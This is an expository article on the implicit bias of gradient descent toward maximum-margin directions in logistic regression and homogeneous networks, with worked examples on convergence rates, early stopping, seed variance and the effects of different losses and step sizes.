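# The implicit bias of gradient descent toward maximum-margin and other limit directions, and the effect of stopping at zero training loss

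## Separable data, margins and the end of training

A classifier is a function that assigns a label to an input, such as "cat" or "dog" to a photograph. Training adjusts the function's weights, the numbers inside it, until its output agrees with a set of labelled examples. The loss measures how badly the current weights fit those examples. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly makes the small change to the weights that lowers the loss fastest. Theorists often study gradient flow, the idealised version with infinitely small steps.

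Modern neural networks often have far more weights than training examples. Many settings of the weights then fit the training data perfectly, and most of them would do badly on new data, as Vardi (2022) points out in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*. Gradient descent nevertheless tends to find settings that do well. Implicit bias is an algorithm's tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit equally well, even though the loss has no term rewarding the ones it reaches. For several models, mathematicians have worked out where gradient descent would end up if it ran forever, but real runs stop sooner, sometimes far from that limit.

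### Linear classifiers and separable data

The simplest case is a linear classifier. The input is a list $x$ of $d$ numbers, the weights are a list $w$ of the same length, and the output is $f(x) = w \cdot x$, the sum of the products of matching entries. The classifier predicts label $+1$ when the output is positive and $-1$ when it is negative. The inputs with output zero form a flat boundary through the origin (a line when $d = 2$), perpendicular to $w$. Appending a constant 1 to every input lets the boundary move off the origin.

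Training data $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_n, y_n)$, with each label $y_i$ equal to $+1$ or $-1$, are separable if some setting of the model's parameters classifies every example correctly. For a linear classifier, this means some weight vector $w$ satisfies $y_i\, w \cdot x_i > 0$ for every $i$.

If one such $w$ exists, infinitely many do. Multiplying $w$ by any positive number changes the size of the outputs but not their sign, so every predicted class stays the same. The direction of $w$ can also change slightly, because the conditions are finitely many strict inequalities, which still hold after any small enough change. So there are also infinitely many separating directions, and they classify some new inputs differently.

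*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with four points. The points $(0.5, 1.5)$ and $(1.5, 0.5)$ have label $+1$, and their negatives $(-0.5, -1.5)$ and $(-1.5, -0.5)$ have label $-1$. Any direction within an arc of about 127 degrees separates them. The weights $(1, 0)$, which use only the first coordinate, and the weights $(1, 1)$ both classify all four points correctly. On the new input $(1, -2)$, the first gives $+1$ and the second gives $-1$.

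The length of $w$ affects the classifier's confidence. Logistic regression, the standard way to fit a linear classifier with probabilities, turns the output $f$ into a probability $1/(1 + e^{-f})$ for the label $+1$. Doubling the weights can raise that probability from 0.73 to 0.88 without changing any predicted class. Length therefore affects calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, but not the error rate, which depends only on the direction of $w$.

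### Margin, normalised margin and homogeneity

The margin is the smallest value of $y_i f(x_i)$ over the training examples. It is positive exactly when the classifier gets every example right. Doubling $w$ doubles the margin, so to compare directions we divide it by the Euclidean length $\|w\|$, which gives the normalised margin. For a linear classifier that separates the data, the normalised margin is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example. Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*, describe it as a signed distance, which is negative when an example is on the wrong side of the boundary.

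In the four-point example the direction $(1, 0)$ has normalised margin 0.5. The diagonal has $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, the most that any direction achieves, which makes it the maximum-margin direction. An equivalent way to find it is to fix the margin and look for the shortest weights that achieve it:

$$\min_w \|w\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\, w \cdot x_i \ge 1 \ \text{for all } i.$$

This is the hard-margin support vector machine, a method from the 1990s. Here its solution is $(0.5, 0.5)$, which has length $1/\sqrt{2}$, and one over that length is again $\sqrt{2}$.

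Neural networks need one more idea. A model is homogeneous of order $D$ if multiplying all its weights by $c > 0$ multiplies its output by $c^D$. A linear classifier has order 1. Take a network with two layers and no biases (constant terms), whose hidden units apply the ReLU function $\max(0, z)$:

$$f(x) = \sum_j a_j \max(0,\, u_j \cdot x).$$

Multiplying every $a_j$ and $u_j$ by $c > 0$ gives the output $c^2 f(x)$, so $D = 2$. One factor of $c$ comes from the hidden layer, since $\max(0, cz) = c \max(0, z)$, and the other comes from the output layer. More generally, the order of a bias-free ReLU network equals its number of layers, as Lyu and Li (2019) note in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*. Adding an output bias would make the network non-homogeneous, because the bias would scale by $c$ while the rest of the output scales by $c^2$. Biases in the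 first hidden layer preserve homogeneity. Skip connections, which carry a layer's input around it, generally break it.

In a homogeneous network, the direction of the whole weight vector again determines every predicted class. The normalised margin becomes the margin divided by $\|w\|^D$, where $w$ now contains the weights of all layers. This quantity is no longer the distance from an example to the decision boundary, although Lyu and Li point out that dividing it by a suitable constant gives a lower bound on that distance. Maximising it is also no longer a convex problem, so a theorem may guarantee only convergence to a KKT point, which satisfies the first-order (Karush-Kuhn-Tucker) conditions of the constrained problem. Vardi compares this to showing that an ordinary minimisation reaches a point where the gradient is zero, which need not be even a local minimum.

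### Two losses and their gradients

Write $m = y f(x)$ for the margin on a single example. The hinge loss is $\max(0, 1 - m)$ and the logistic loss is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$. For a linear classifier their gradients with respect to the weights are

$$\nabla_w \ell_{\text{hinge}} = \begin{cases} -y\,x & \text{if } m < 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } m \ge 1 \end{cases} \qquad\qquad \nabla_w \ell_{\text{logistic}} = -\frac{y\,x}{1 + e^{m}}.$$

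(The hinge has a kink at exactly $m = 1$, where zero is the usual convention. For other models, the gradient of $f$ with respect to its weights takes the place of $x$.)

Both gradients push $w$ in the direction $y\,x$, which raises the margin on that example. The hinge gradient stays at full strength until the margin reaches 1, then drops to zero. Once every example has margin 1 or more, the total gradient is zero and training stops. Wu, Póczos and Singh (2018), in *Towards Understanding the Generalization Bias of Two Layer Convolutional Linear Classifiers*, call the hinge a "fit-then-stop" version of a loss whose gradient would never reach zero. Geiger, Jacot and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning*, trained wide networks on a squared hinge for a similar reason, since a run with enough weights ends in finite time.

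The gradient of the logistic loss with respect to the margin shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero. Its magnitude is 0.5 at margin 0, about 0.007 at margin 5 and about 0.00005 at margin 10. On separable data, no finite $w$ minimizes the total loss, because lengthening a separating $w$ always lowers it. The same is true of other exponential-tailed losses, which shrink exponentially with the margin. These include cross-entropy, the version of the logistic loss for more than two classes.

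### Three events that are easy to confuse

Zero training error means that the classifier's predictions match every training label. Such a classifier is called interpolating, even if some of the labels are wrong. Zero training loss means that the loss function equals zero on the training data. Convergence in direction means that $w / \|w\|$ converges to a limit.

Training error reaches zero well before training loss, which may never reach zero. Lyu and Li note that once the logistic loss summed over the training set drops below $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, the training error must be zero, because a single misclassified example contributes at least that much. The loss can still fall from there toward zero. In an image classifier that Soudry and colleagues trained with cross-entropy, the training error was already zero at epoch 2,000 (an epoch is one pass through the data). Between epochs 2,000 and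 4,000, the loss fell from $10^{-4}$ to $3 \times 10^{-5}$ and the weights they tracked kept growing.

Zero loss does not imply convergence in direction. For the four points above, $w = (2, 0)$ gives margins of 1 and 3, so the hinge loss is exactly zero and gradient descent on it stays at $w$, 45 degrees away from the maximum-margin direction. Gradient descent on the logistic loss keeps moving from the same weights. The examples with margin 1 contribute about six times as much to the gradient as those with margin 3, and the next step points roughly along $(0.41, 0.85)$, which turns $w$ towards the maximum-margin direction. Soudry and colleagues proved that the direction of $w$ converges to the maximum-margin direction from any starting point if the steps are small enough.

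A logistic run has no natural end, so practitioners must choose when to stop, using a fixed number of steps, a threshold on the loss, or a score on held-out validation data. If the limit direction misclassifies even one validation example, the loss on that example grows without bound as the weights grow, so the validation loss eventually rises even while the validation error improves. Soudry and colleagues recommend monitoring the error instead. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2020) warn in *Do We Need Zero Training Loss After Achieving Zero Training Error?* that, because of randomness, the best stopping epoch in one run may be a poor choice in the next. They instead keep the training loss near a small positive level by reversing the gradient whenever the loss drops below it.

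Rounding can also stop logistic training unintentionally, because the gradient is guaranteed never to vanish only in exact arithmetic. In *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) report that standard code for cross-entropy rounds both the loss and the gradient on the correct class's output to zero beyond a margin of about 16.6 in 32-bit arithmetic, and beyond 5.5 in the 16-bit format bf16. The gradients on the wrong classes survive, so the weights can still change, but the effect on learning can be large. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) found that test accuracy in small networks trained on modular arithmetic stopped improving when this rounding set in, which happened earlier with 32-bit than with 64-bit numbers.

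### The contrast with least squares

Least-squares regression is a simpler case because a finite solution exists. Let the rows of a matrix $X$ be the inputs and let $y$ contain the target values. We minimise $\tfrac{1}{2}\|Xw - y\|^2$ with more weights than examples. If some $w$ fits the data exactly, then infinitely many do, because adding any vector $z$ with $Xz = 0$ to $w$ doesn't change the predictions on the training data.

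The gradient is $X^\top(Xw - y)$, a weighted sum of the rows of $X$, so a run that starts at $w = 0$ never leaves the space those rows span. Every vector $z$ with $Xz = 0$ is orthogonal to that space. If the run reaches the exact fit $w^\dagger$, any other exact fit has the form $w^\dagger + z$, and by Pythagoras $\|w^\dagger + z\|^2 = \|w^\dagger\|^2 + \|z\|^2$. Gradient descent from zero therefore ends at the exact fit with the smallest norm. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) proves this for gradient flow. From any other starting point, the run ends at the exact fit nearest that point.

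The distance from $w$ to $w^\dagger$ is at most a constant times the remaining error $\|Xw - y\|$, which shrinks exponentially under gradient flow. Once the loss is tiny, $w$ is therefore close to $w^\dagger$, and the exact stopping time hardly matters. On separable data with logistic loss, the loss can be tiny while the direction of $w$ is still far from its limit. The limit direction does not depend on the starting point, but the direction of $w$ when training stops early may still depend on it heavily.

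In the kernel regime, which very wide networks can enter, a network trains like a linear model with fixed features. In the rich regime, the features change during training. Which regime a network is in depends partly on the size of its initial weights.

### Why the margin might matter, and what the seed changes

The intuition for preferring a large margin is that a new input resembling a training example should land on the same side of the boundary, and a wide gap leaves room for the difference. A bound that Bartlett and Shawe-Taylor proved in 1999, which Larsen and Schalburg restate, makes this precise. Suppose that all inputs have length at most 1 and that a linear classifier with $\|w\| = 1$ has margin at least $\gamma$ on all $n$ training examples. Then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ over the draw of those examples, its error rate on new data is at most

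$$c \left( \frac{\ln^2 n}{\gamma^2 n} + \frac{\ln(e/\delta)}{n} \right)$$

for some constant $c$. The input dimension $d$ does not appear, so the bound can be useful even with far more weights than examples. Halving the margin costs about a factor of four in data. Larsen and Schalburg sharpened the logarithm and showed that their version matches a known lower bound up to constants.

That settles the worst case over data distributions, but on a particular dataset the classifier with the larger margin does not necessarily have the lower test error. Zhao calls the margin theory "an important clue, not a complete explanation". The margin explanation is even weaker for neural networks. Margin bounds exist for them, but Vardi notes that it is unclear whether these bounds are tight enough to explain what happens in practice.

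Test error also depends on random choices in training, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. The seed, the number that starts a program's random-number generator, typically fixes these choices. Seed variance is the variation between runs that differ only in these choices. *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (2024) cites work in which changing even a single bit of the initial weights led to a very different network.

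The variance between training seeds depends on what is measured. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained many networks on CIFAR-10, a standard small-image dataset, and found pairs of seeds more than one percentage point apart in test accuracy. Jordan argues that nearly all of this gap is noise from the finite test set rather than a real difference in quality. Other properties vary far more. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 28.8% across ten seeds for certified robustness (roughly, how often one can prove that no small change to an input alters its label), compared with 0.1% for accuracy in an earlier study of ImageNet classifiers.

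Some of this variation may come from where training stops. Even if every seed leads towards the same limit direction, runs that stop early can differ because some got closer to it than others. Wu and colleagues explain the spread in their experiments this way. So for any given model there are three things to find out: what limit the weights approach, how far from it they are when training stops, and whether that remaining distance changes the test error, the calibration or the spread between seeds by enough to matter.

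## Logistic regression on separable data

For linear classifiers, Soudry and colleagues proved more than convergence in direction. They described the weights themselves after $t$ steps of gradient descent:

$$w(t) = \hat w \log t + \rho(t).$$

Here $\hat w$ is the solution of the hard-margin support vector machine, the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. The remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost all datasets. The first term grows slowly but without bound, so $\rho(t)$ becomes negligible relative to it, and $w/\|w\|$ converges to $\hat w/\|\hat w\|$.

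The theorem assumes separable data and a fixed step size, and holds from any starting point. The loss must be smooth and decrease towards zero, with a slope that shrinks like $e^{-m}$ once the margin $m$ is large. The logistic loss meets these requirements. The step size must be below $2/(\beta\sigma^2)$, where $\beta$ is the largest curvature of the loss (1/4 for the logistic loss) and $\sigma^2$ is the largest eigenvalue of $\sum_i x_i x_i^\top$. For the four points in the earlier example, any step size below 1 works. "Almost all" is meant in the technical sense that a dataset drawn from any absolutely continuous distribution meets the condition with probability 1 (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2019, *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*).

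### Why the closest examples decide the direction

The idea of the proof is easiest to see with the exponential loss $e^{-m}$, which the logistic loss closely matches at large margins. Write $z_i = y_i x_i$, so that the margin on example $i$ is $w \cdot z_i$. The total loss is $L(w) = \sum_i e^{-w \cdot z_i}$, and each step moves $w$ along

$$-\nabla L(w) = \sum_i e^{-w \cdot z_i}\, z_i.$$

This sum is not zero at any finite $w$, because its inner product with any weight vector that separates the data is a sum of positive numbers. Small enough steps still drive the gradient towards zero, because each step lowers the loss by at least a fixed multiple of the squared length of the gradient, and the loss cannot drop below zero. The gradient can approach zero only if every margin grows to infinity, so the length of $w$ must also grow to infinity.

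If $w/\|w\|$ approaches some unit vector $v$, example $i$ enters the gradient with a coefficient of roughly $e^{-\|w\|\, v \cdot z_i}$. The coefficient of an example with $v \cdot z_i = 1.5$ is then about 0.7% of that of an example with $v \cdot z_i = 1$ when $\|w\| = 10$, and about 0.005% when $\|w\| = 20$. Late in training, the gradient is therefore almost entirely a non-negative combination of the support vectors, which are the examples nearest the boundary.

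The weights are the starting point plus the sum of all the steps. The late steps add up to something infinitely long, while the start and the early steps stay fixed, so $v$ must itself be a non-negative combination of support vectors. Rescaling $v$ to have margin 1 gives a vector $\hat w$ with

$$\hat w = \sum_i \alpha_i z_i, \qquad \alpha_i \ge 0, \qquad \hat w \cdot z_i \ge 1, \qquad \alpha_i = 0 \ \text{ whenever } \ \hat w \cdot z_i > 1.$$

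These are the KKT conditions of the support vector machine. The problem is convex, so a point that satisfies them is the optimum, and in this case a direct check is short. Let $u$ be any vector with $u \cdot z_i \ge 1$ for all $i$. Then

$$\hat w \cdot u = \sum_i \alpha_i\, z_i \cdot u \;\ge\; \sum_i \alpha_i = \sum_i \alpha_i\, z_i \cdot \hat w = \|\hat w\|^2.$$

Since $\hat w \cdot u$ is at most $\|\hat w\| \|u\|$, the vector $u$ is at least as long as $\hat w$.

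The weights grow logarithmically because that growth rate matches the size of the gradient. If $w = \hat w \log t$, each support vector has margin $\log t$, so its loss is $e^{-\log t} = 1/t$, which is also the rate at which $\log t$ grows. An example with $\hat w \cdot z_i = \theta > 1$ has a gradient coefficient of only $t^{-\theta}$, so its contributions add up to a finite amount over the whole run.

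All this takes for granted that the direction converges. Soudry and colleagues close the gap by tracking the remainder, and for gradient flow on the exponential loss their proof fits in a few lines. Choose a fixed vector $\tilde w$ with $e^{-\tilde w \cdot z_i} = \alpha_i$ for every support vector, and let $r(t) = w(t) - \hat w \log t - \tilde w$. Differentiating gives

$$\frac{1}{2}\frac{d}{dt}\|r\|^2 = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i \in S} \alpha_i \left(e^{-r \cdot z_i} - 1\right) r \cdot z_i \;+\; \sum_{i \notin S} e^{-w \cdot z_i}\, r \cdot z_i,$$

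where $S$ is the set of support vectors. No term in the first sum is positive, because $s(e^{-s} - 1) \le 0$ for every number $s$. The second sum is at most a constant times $t^{-\theta}$, where $\theta > 1$ is now the smallest value of $\hat w \cdot z_i$ outside $S$, and this has a finite integral. So $r$ stays bounded.

### Ties, several classes and the bias term

The vector $\tilde w$ exists only if $\alpha_i$ is positive for every support vector, which is why the theorem includes the words "almost all". An exception is the dataset with examples $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, both labelled $+1$. The shortest weights with margin 1 are $(1, 0)$. Both examples lie on the margin, but $\hat w$ equals the first example alone, so the second has $\alpha = 0$. Under gradient flow, $w_1$ grows like $\log t$ as usual, but $w_2$ grows like $\log \log t$ instead of staying bounded. The direction still converges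 to $(1, 0)$, though slightly more slowly. Shifting the second example slightly to the left or right makes $\alpha_i$ positive for every support vector.

The first version of the theorem excluded such datasets. Soudry and colleagues later covered them, with a remainder that grows at most like $\log \log t$. In parallel work, Ji and Telgarsky also proved convergence to the maximum-margin direction for these datasets in *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression* (2018). Their rate for the direction was slower, but they also analyzed data that no linear classifier separates. They pick out the largest group of examples that some weight vector classifies correctly while giving output zero on all the others. The weights settle at a finite optimum on the remaining examples while growing along the maximum-margin direction of the separable group. The path therefore follows a ray that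 generally does not pass through the origin.

With more than two classes, each class $k$ has its own weight vector $w_k$, and the classifier predicts the class with the largest output. Soudry and colleagues proved that cross-entropy training gives $w_k(t) = \hat w_k \log t + \rho_k(t)$, again with bounded $\rho_k$ for almost all separable datasets. The vectors $\hat w_k$ minimise $\sum_k \|w_k\|^2$ subject to the correct class's output exceeding every other output by at least 1 on each training example.

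Appending a constant 1 to every input turns the bias $b$ into one more weight, and the theorem applies to the longer weight vector. Gradient descent then converges in direction to the solution that minimises $\|w\|^2 + b^2$, whereas the usual support vector machine minimises $\|w\|^2$ alone. The two can give very different boundaries. For example, with one positive example at 8 on the number line and one negative example at $-2$, the usual machine places the boundary halfway between them, at 3. Minimising $w^2 + b^2$ instead gives $w = 0.4$ and $b = -0.2$, which places the boundary at 0.5, much closer to the negative example.

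### How slowly the direction converges

Dividing $\hat w \log t + \rho$ by its length shows that $w/\|w\|$ misses its limit by about $\|\rho_\perp\| / (\|\hat w\| \log t)$, where $\rho_\perp$ is the part of $\rho$ perpendicular to $\hat w$. The distance to the limit direction therefore shrinks like $1/\log t$, and so does the gap between the current normalised margin and the largest possible one. (On degenerate datasets the direction can pick up an extra factor of $\log\log t$, though the margin does not.)

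The loss shrinks much faster, like $1/t$. Bao (2026), in *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics*, gives a short derivation for gradient flow on the average exponential loss. Suppose that all inputs have length at most 1 and that the largest normalised margin is $\gamma$. The length of the gradient then lies between $\gamma L$ and $L$. Under gradient flow the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient, so $dL/dt$ lies between $-L^2$ and $-\gamma^2 L^2$. Integrating gives

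$$\frac{1}{1/L(0) + t} \;\le\; L(t) \;\le\; \frac{1}{1/L(0) + \gamma^2 t}.$$

A dataset of two examples shows the contrast exactly. Let the inputs be $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, both labelled $+1$, and run gradient flow from $w = 0$ on the summed exponential loss $e^{-2w_1} + e^{-w_2}$. The two coordinates evolve separately:

$$\frac{dw_1}{dt} = 2e^{-2w_1}, \qquad \frac{dw_2}{dt} = e^{-w_2}.$$

From the first equation, $e^{2w_1}$ grows at the constant rate 4, and from the second, $e^{w_2}$ grows at the constant rate 1. Hence

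$$w_1(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1 + 4t), \qquad w_2(t) = \log(1 + t), \qquad L = \frac{1}{1+4t} + \frac{1}{1+t} \approx \frac{1.25}{t}.$$

The shortest weight vector with $2w_1 \ge 1$ and $w_2 \ge 1$ is $\hat w = (0.5, 1)$, so the limit direction is $(1, 2)$. The remainder $\rho(t)$ converges to $(\log 2, 0)$. The direction of the weights converges slowly only because of this remainder.

| $t$ | Loss | Length of $w$ | Angle to the limit | Normalised margin |
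|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10$ | $0.12$ | 3.0 | 11° | 0.791 |
| $10^3$ | $1.25 \times 10^{-3}$ | 8.1 | 4.4° | 0.857 |
| $10^6$ | $1.25 \times 10^{-6}$ | 15.8 | 2.3° | 0.876 |
| $10^{12}$ | $1.25 \times 10^{-12}$ | 31.2 | 1.1° | 0.885 |
| limit | 0 | infinite | 0° | 0.894 |

For large $t$ the angle is roughly $32/\log t$ degrees, so halving it requires squaring $t$, which also roughly squares the loss. Getting within a tenth of a degree would take $t \approx 10^{138}$. Even $t = 10^{12}$ is impractical, since reaching it would take about 32 years at a thousand steps of size 1 per second. If the weights are stored as 32-bit numbers, the updates become too small to change them after about two million steps, and $w$ stops about 2 degrees short of the limit.

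The number of copies of each example also affects the direction of $w$ at any realistic stopping time, though not in the limit. If the dataset contains 1,000 copies of $(2, 0)$ and still only one of $(0, 1)$, the maximum-margin direction does not change, because duplicates add no new constraints. But $w_1$ becomes $\tfrac12 \log(1 + 4000t)$, and the angle to the limit is 12 degrees at $t = 10^6$ and still 6.5 degrees at $t = 10^{12}$.

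This fits a general result in Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Characterizing the implicit bias via a primal-dual analysis*. For the exponential loss with a constant step size, they proved that the distance to the maximum-margin direction shrinks like $\ln n / \ln t$, where $n$ is the number of examples, and that this rate is tight in both $n$ and $t$. A factor of $\ln n$ is usually harmless, but here the denominator is also only a logarithm. With 50,000 examples and 100,000 steps, the ratio is 0.94. (The step size and the loss tail also affect the rate, as Nacson and colleagues showed.)

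The logarithmic rate describes late training, and $w$ can turn toward its limit direction much faster early on. In the two-example run, $w$ starts in the direction $(2, 1)$, 37 degrees from the limit, and covers more than two thirds of that angle by $t = 10$. Bao saw the same pattern in simulations, where $w$ aligned well with the maximum-margin direction while its length was still growing slowly. For this early phase, Bao proved a much weaker alignment, in which the cosine of the angle reaches about $\gamma$ in general and $\sqrt{\gamma}$ on favourable datasets. With $\gamma = 0.1$, even $\sqrt{\gamma}$ corresponds to an angle of about 72 degrees. Explaining the closer alignment in the simulations remains an open problem.

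### The starting point and the seed

In logistic regression, as in least squares, part of the starting point can survive forever, but here the growing weights swamp it. Soudry and colleagues give an example with a single training point, $(1, 0)$ with label $+1$. The gradient has no second component, so under gradient flow

$$w_1(t) = \log\left(t + e^{w_1(0)}\right), \qquad w_2(t) = w_2(0).$$

Suppose one seed starts the weights at $(0, 1)$ and another at $(0, -1)$. The angle between the two weight vectors is 16 degrees at $t = 10^3$, 8 degrees at $t = 10^6$ and 4 degrees at $t = 10^{12}$. If test inputs point in uniformly random directions, the two classifiers disagree on 9%, 4.6% and 2.3% of them at those times. Seed variance vanishes in the limit, but some remains at any finite stopping time, and halving the disagreement requires roughly squaring the number of steps.

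The remaining difference between seeds depends on the size of the starting weights. If the seeds start at $(0, 0.01)$ and $(0, -0.01)$ instead, the angle at $t = 10^3$ is under 0.2 degrees. If every run starts from zero and uses the full dataset at each step, the runs are identical. People usually start ordinary logistic regression at or near zero, so this source of seed variance is small there.

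Sometimes the starting point affects only how long convergence takes. In the two-example dataset, the support vectors span the whole plane, and $\rho(t)$ converges to $(\log 2, 0)$ from any starting point. But a run that starts with $w_2 = 10$ has $w_2(t) = \log(e^{10} + t)$, which barely changes until $t$ is comparable to $e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$.

Large starting weights arise when training on a new task begins from weights that fit an old one. Xiao and Jia (2026), in *Ideal Paths for Approximating Logistic Gradient Descent Trajectories at Large Initialization*, start the weights $w$ at $R u_0$, where $u_0$ is a fixed vector and $R$ is large, and show that $w/R$ closely follows a path made of finitely many straight segments. At first, the examples that the old weights misclassify contribute gradients of nearly maximum size, until no margin is negative. This takes a number of steps proportional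 to $R$. After that, the gradients are exponentially small. The weights move in the direction of the example with the smallest margin until a second example ties with it, then in a direction that combines the two, and so on.

Two runs with the same limit direction can therefore pass through quite different classifiers. In one of Xiao and Jia's examples, the weights at the start and end of the path both classify an evaluation point correctly, and its loss under both tends to zero as $R$ grows. In between, the weights misclassify the point, and its loss peaks at about $R/25$. Stopping near the peak would give a worse result on that point than the starting weights, although the limit direction classifies it correctly.

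### How fast validation loss rises

The formula for $w(t)$ also gives the speed at which validation loss rises when the limit direction misclassifies a validation example. Let $z$ be the signed input of that example, with $\hat w \cdot z = -c$ for some $c > 0$. The logistic loss $\log(1 + e^{-m})$ is always larger than $-m$. The loss on this example is therefore larger than

$$-w(t) \cdot z = c \log t - \rho(t) \cdot z.$$

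Since $\rho$ is bounded, the right-hand side grows like $c \log t$. The other validation examples cannot cancel this growth, because their losses are never negative. In most real problems, the limit direction misclassifies at least one validation example.

In the two-example run, suppose the validation set is $(-3, 2)$, labelled $+1$, and $(1, 1)$, labelled $-1$. At $t = 10$ the classifier gets both wrong, and their logistic losses total 5.4. By about $t = 61$ the direction of $w$ has turned far enough for the classifier to get the first one right. By $t = 1000$ the validation error has halved, but the total loss has doubled to 11.3, nearly all of it from the second example. Stopping when the validation loss started to rise would have kept the classifier with the higher validation error.

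That is why Soudry and colleagues prefer to watch the validation error. They also warn against stopping because the training loss seems to have levelled off.

Their argument that a rising validation loss "does not actually represent the model getting worse" holds for predicted classes, but not for predicted probabilities. The probability that the model gives to the true label of the misclassified example falls like $t^{-c}$, from about 0.014 at $t = 10$ to 0.000016 at $t = 1000$ in the example above. For a user who relies on the probabilities, such as a doctor making a diagnosis, the later model is much worse on this case. Dividing all outputs by a constant after training can reduce the overconfidence without changing any predicted class, but the constant must be chosen on held-out data, because scaling up a separating $w$ always lowers the loss on the training set.

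## Changing the loss, the step size or the optimiser

The theorem for logistic regression assumes a loss with an exponential tail, a small constant step size and plain gradient descent. A different loss can change the limit direction. A different step size mostly changes how long the weights take to approach that direction, and a different optimiser can replace the Euclidean margin with another kind of margin.

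### Which loss tails give the maximum margin

Late in logistic training, the nearest examples supply almost all of the gradient. That fails if the slope of the loss shrinks only like a power of the margin. Take a loss that equals $1/m$ at large margins $m$, so that its slope has size $1/m^2$. On the earlier examples $(2,0)$ and $(0,1)$, gradient flow eventually follows

$$\frac{dw_1}{dt} = \frac{2}{(2w_1)^2}, \qquad \frac{dw_2}{dt} = \frac{1}{w_2^2}.$$

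Then $w_1^3$ grows like $3t/2$ and $w_2^3$ like $3t$, so the direction tends to $(1, 2^{1/3}) \approx (1, 1.26)$, which is 12 degrees from the maximum-margin direction $(1,2)$. The example $(2,0)$ ends up with the larger margin, but its gradient coefficient stays at about 40% of the other example's indefinitely. With 1,000 copies of $(2,0)$, the limit direction moves to about $(7.9, 1)$, whereas under an exponential tail it would stay at $(1,2)$.

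A slope of size $m^{-k}$ gives the limit $(1, 2^{(k-1)/(k+1)})$, which approaches $(1,2)$ as $k$ grows but never reaches it. Nacson and colleagues proved that the limit is the maximum-margin direction when the slope eventually drops below every power of $1/m$. This covers the logistic loss and any loss with slope $e^{-m^\nu}$ for $\nu > 0$. Their theorem also covers linear networks of any depth, which multiply several weight matrices with no nonlinearity between them. It assumes that the tail does not oscillate, that the loss goes to zero, and that the weights and the gradient both converge in direction.

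Under further technical conditions on the tail, Nacson and colleagues found that no loss in this family beats the $1/\log t$ rate that exponential tails achieve for the margin with a bounded step size. They call the result "somewhat surprising" and offer no intuitive explanation, but small examples show drawbacks to both heavier and lighter tails. With the heavier tail $e^{-\sqrt m}$, the weights in the two-example run grow faster, like $(\log t)^2$, but the gap between the two margins grows too, and relative to the margins it is about twice as large as with an exponential tail. With the lighter tail $e^{-m^2}$, the weights grow only like $\sqrt{\log t}$, so the starting point affects the direction for longer. In the earlier example with two seeds that start at $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, the directions at $t = 10^6$ are 28 degrees apart instead of 8.

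### Dividing the step by the loss

Gradient descent slows down on separable data because the gradient shrinks along with the loss. Normalised gradient descent compensates by dividing by the loss:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t \frac{\nabla L(w_t)}{L(w_t)}, \qquad \eta_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt{t+1}}.$$

For the exponential loss and inputs of length at most 1, the gradient's length lies between $\gamma L$ and $L$, where $\gamma$ is the largest normalised margin. Each step therefore has length between $\gamma\eta_t$ and $\eta_t$. The weights grow like $\sqrt t$ instead of $\log t$. Nacson and colleagues proved that the gap to the largest margin shrinks at least as fast as a constant times $\log t/\sqrt t$, on any separable dataset and from any starting point. This nearly matches the $1/\sqrt t$ rate of the best methods they know of that use the whole dataset at each step.

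On the two-example dataset, normalised gradient descent reaches a loss of $1.25 \times 10^{-6}$ in about 90 steps instead of a million, and $1.25 \times 10^{-12}$ in about 330 steps instead of $10^{12}$.

Nacson and colleagues also tried normalised gradient descent on neural networks, which their theorem does not cover. On MNIST (handwritten digits), a two-layer ReLU network reached 1.4% test error after 3,000 steps, against 1.91% with plain gradient descent. On CIFAR-10, a larger convolutional network reached 6.93%, against 9.90% with plain gradient descent. Both methods ran for the same number of steps in each comparison, and on MNIST the normalised run also ended at a much lower training loss, so these results do not show that a larger margin caused the improvement. Ordinary training on small batches, with momentum (a running average of past gradients) and weight decay (a pull of the weights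 towards zero), still did better on CIFAR-10, at 4.45%.

### Large constant steps

Using a large constant step $\eta$ from the start can also speed up training. For the logistic loss averaged over $n$ examples, again with inputs of length at most 1, classical theory requires $\eta$ below 8. With larger steps the loss can rise, because a step that corrects some examples may overshoot and push others to the wrong side of the boundary.

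The oscillation stops because the curvature of the logistic loss is never larger than the loss. Once the loss drops to $2/\eta$, the curvature is low enough for step size $\eta$, and the loss never rises again. From then on the loss falls roughly like $1/(\eta t)$, so larger steps reduce it faster, provided that the oscillation ends before training does. Jingfeng Wu and colleagues proved in 2024 that the oscillation lasts at most on the order of $\eta/\gamma^2$ steps, up to logarithmic factors.

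Crawshaw and Liu (2026), in *Tight Bounds for Logistic Regression with Large Stepsize Gradient Descent*, removed the dependence on $\eta$ for two-dimensional inputs. For runs that start at zero with a large enough $\eta$, they showed that the loss drops below $1/(8\eta)$ within a constant times

$$\frac{n}{\gamma} + \frac{\log(1/\gamma)}{\gamma^2}$$

steps. In two dimensions, the weights can avoid the low-loss region for long only by repeatedly jumping over it. Each jump multiplies their component along the maximum-margin direction by at least $1 + \gamma^2$. That component is already at least $\eta\gamma/2$ after the first step, and jumps become impossible once it exceeds $\eta/\gamma$. The ratio of these two values is $2/\gamma^2$, which does not involve $\eta$.

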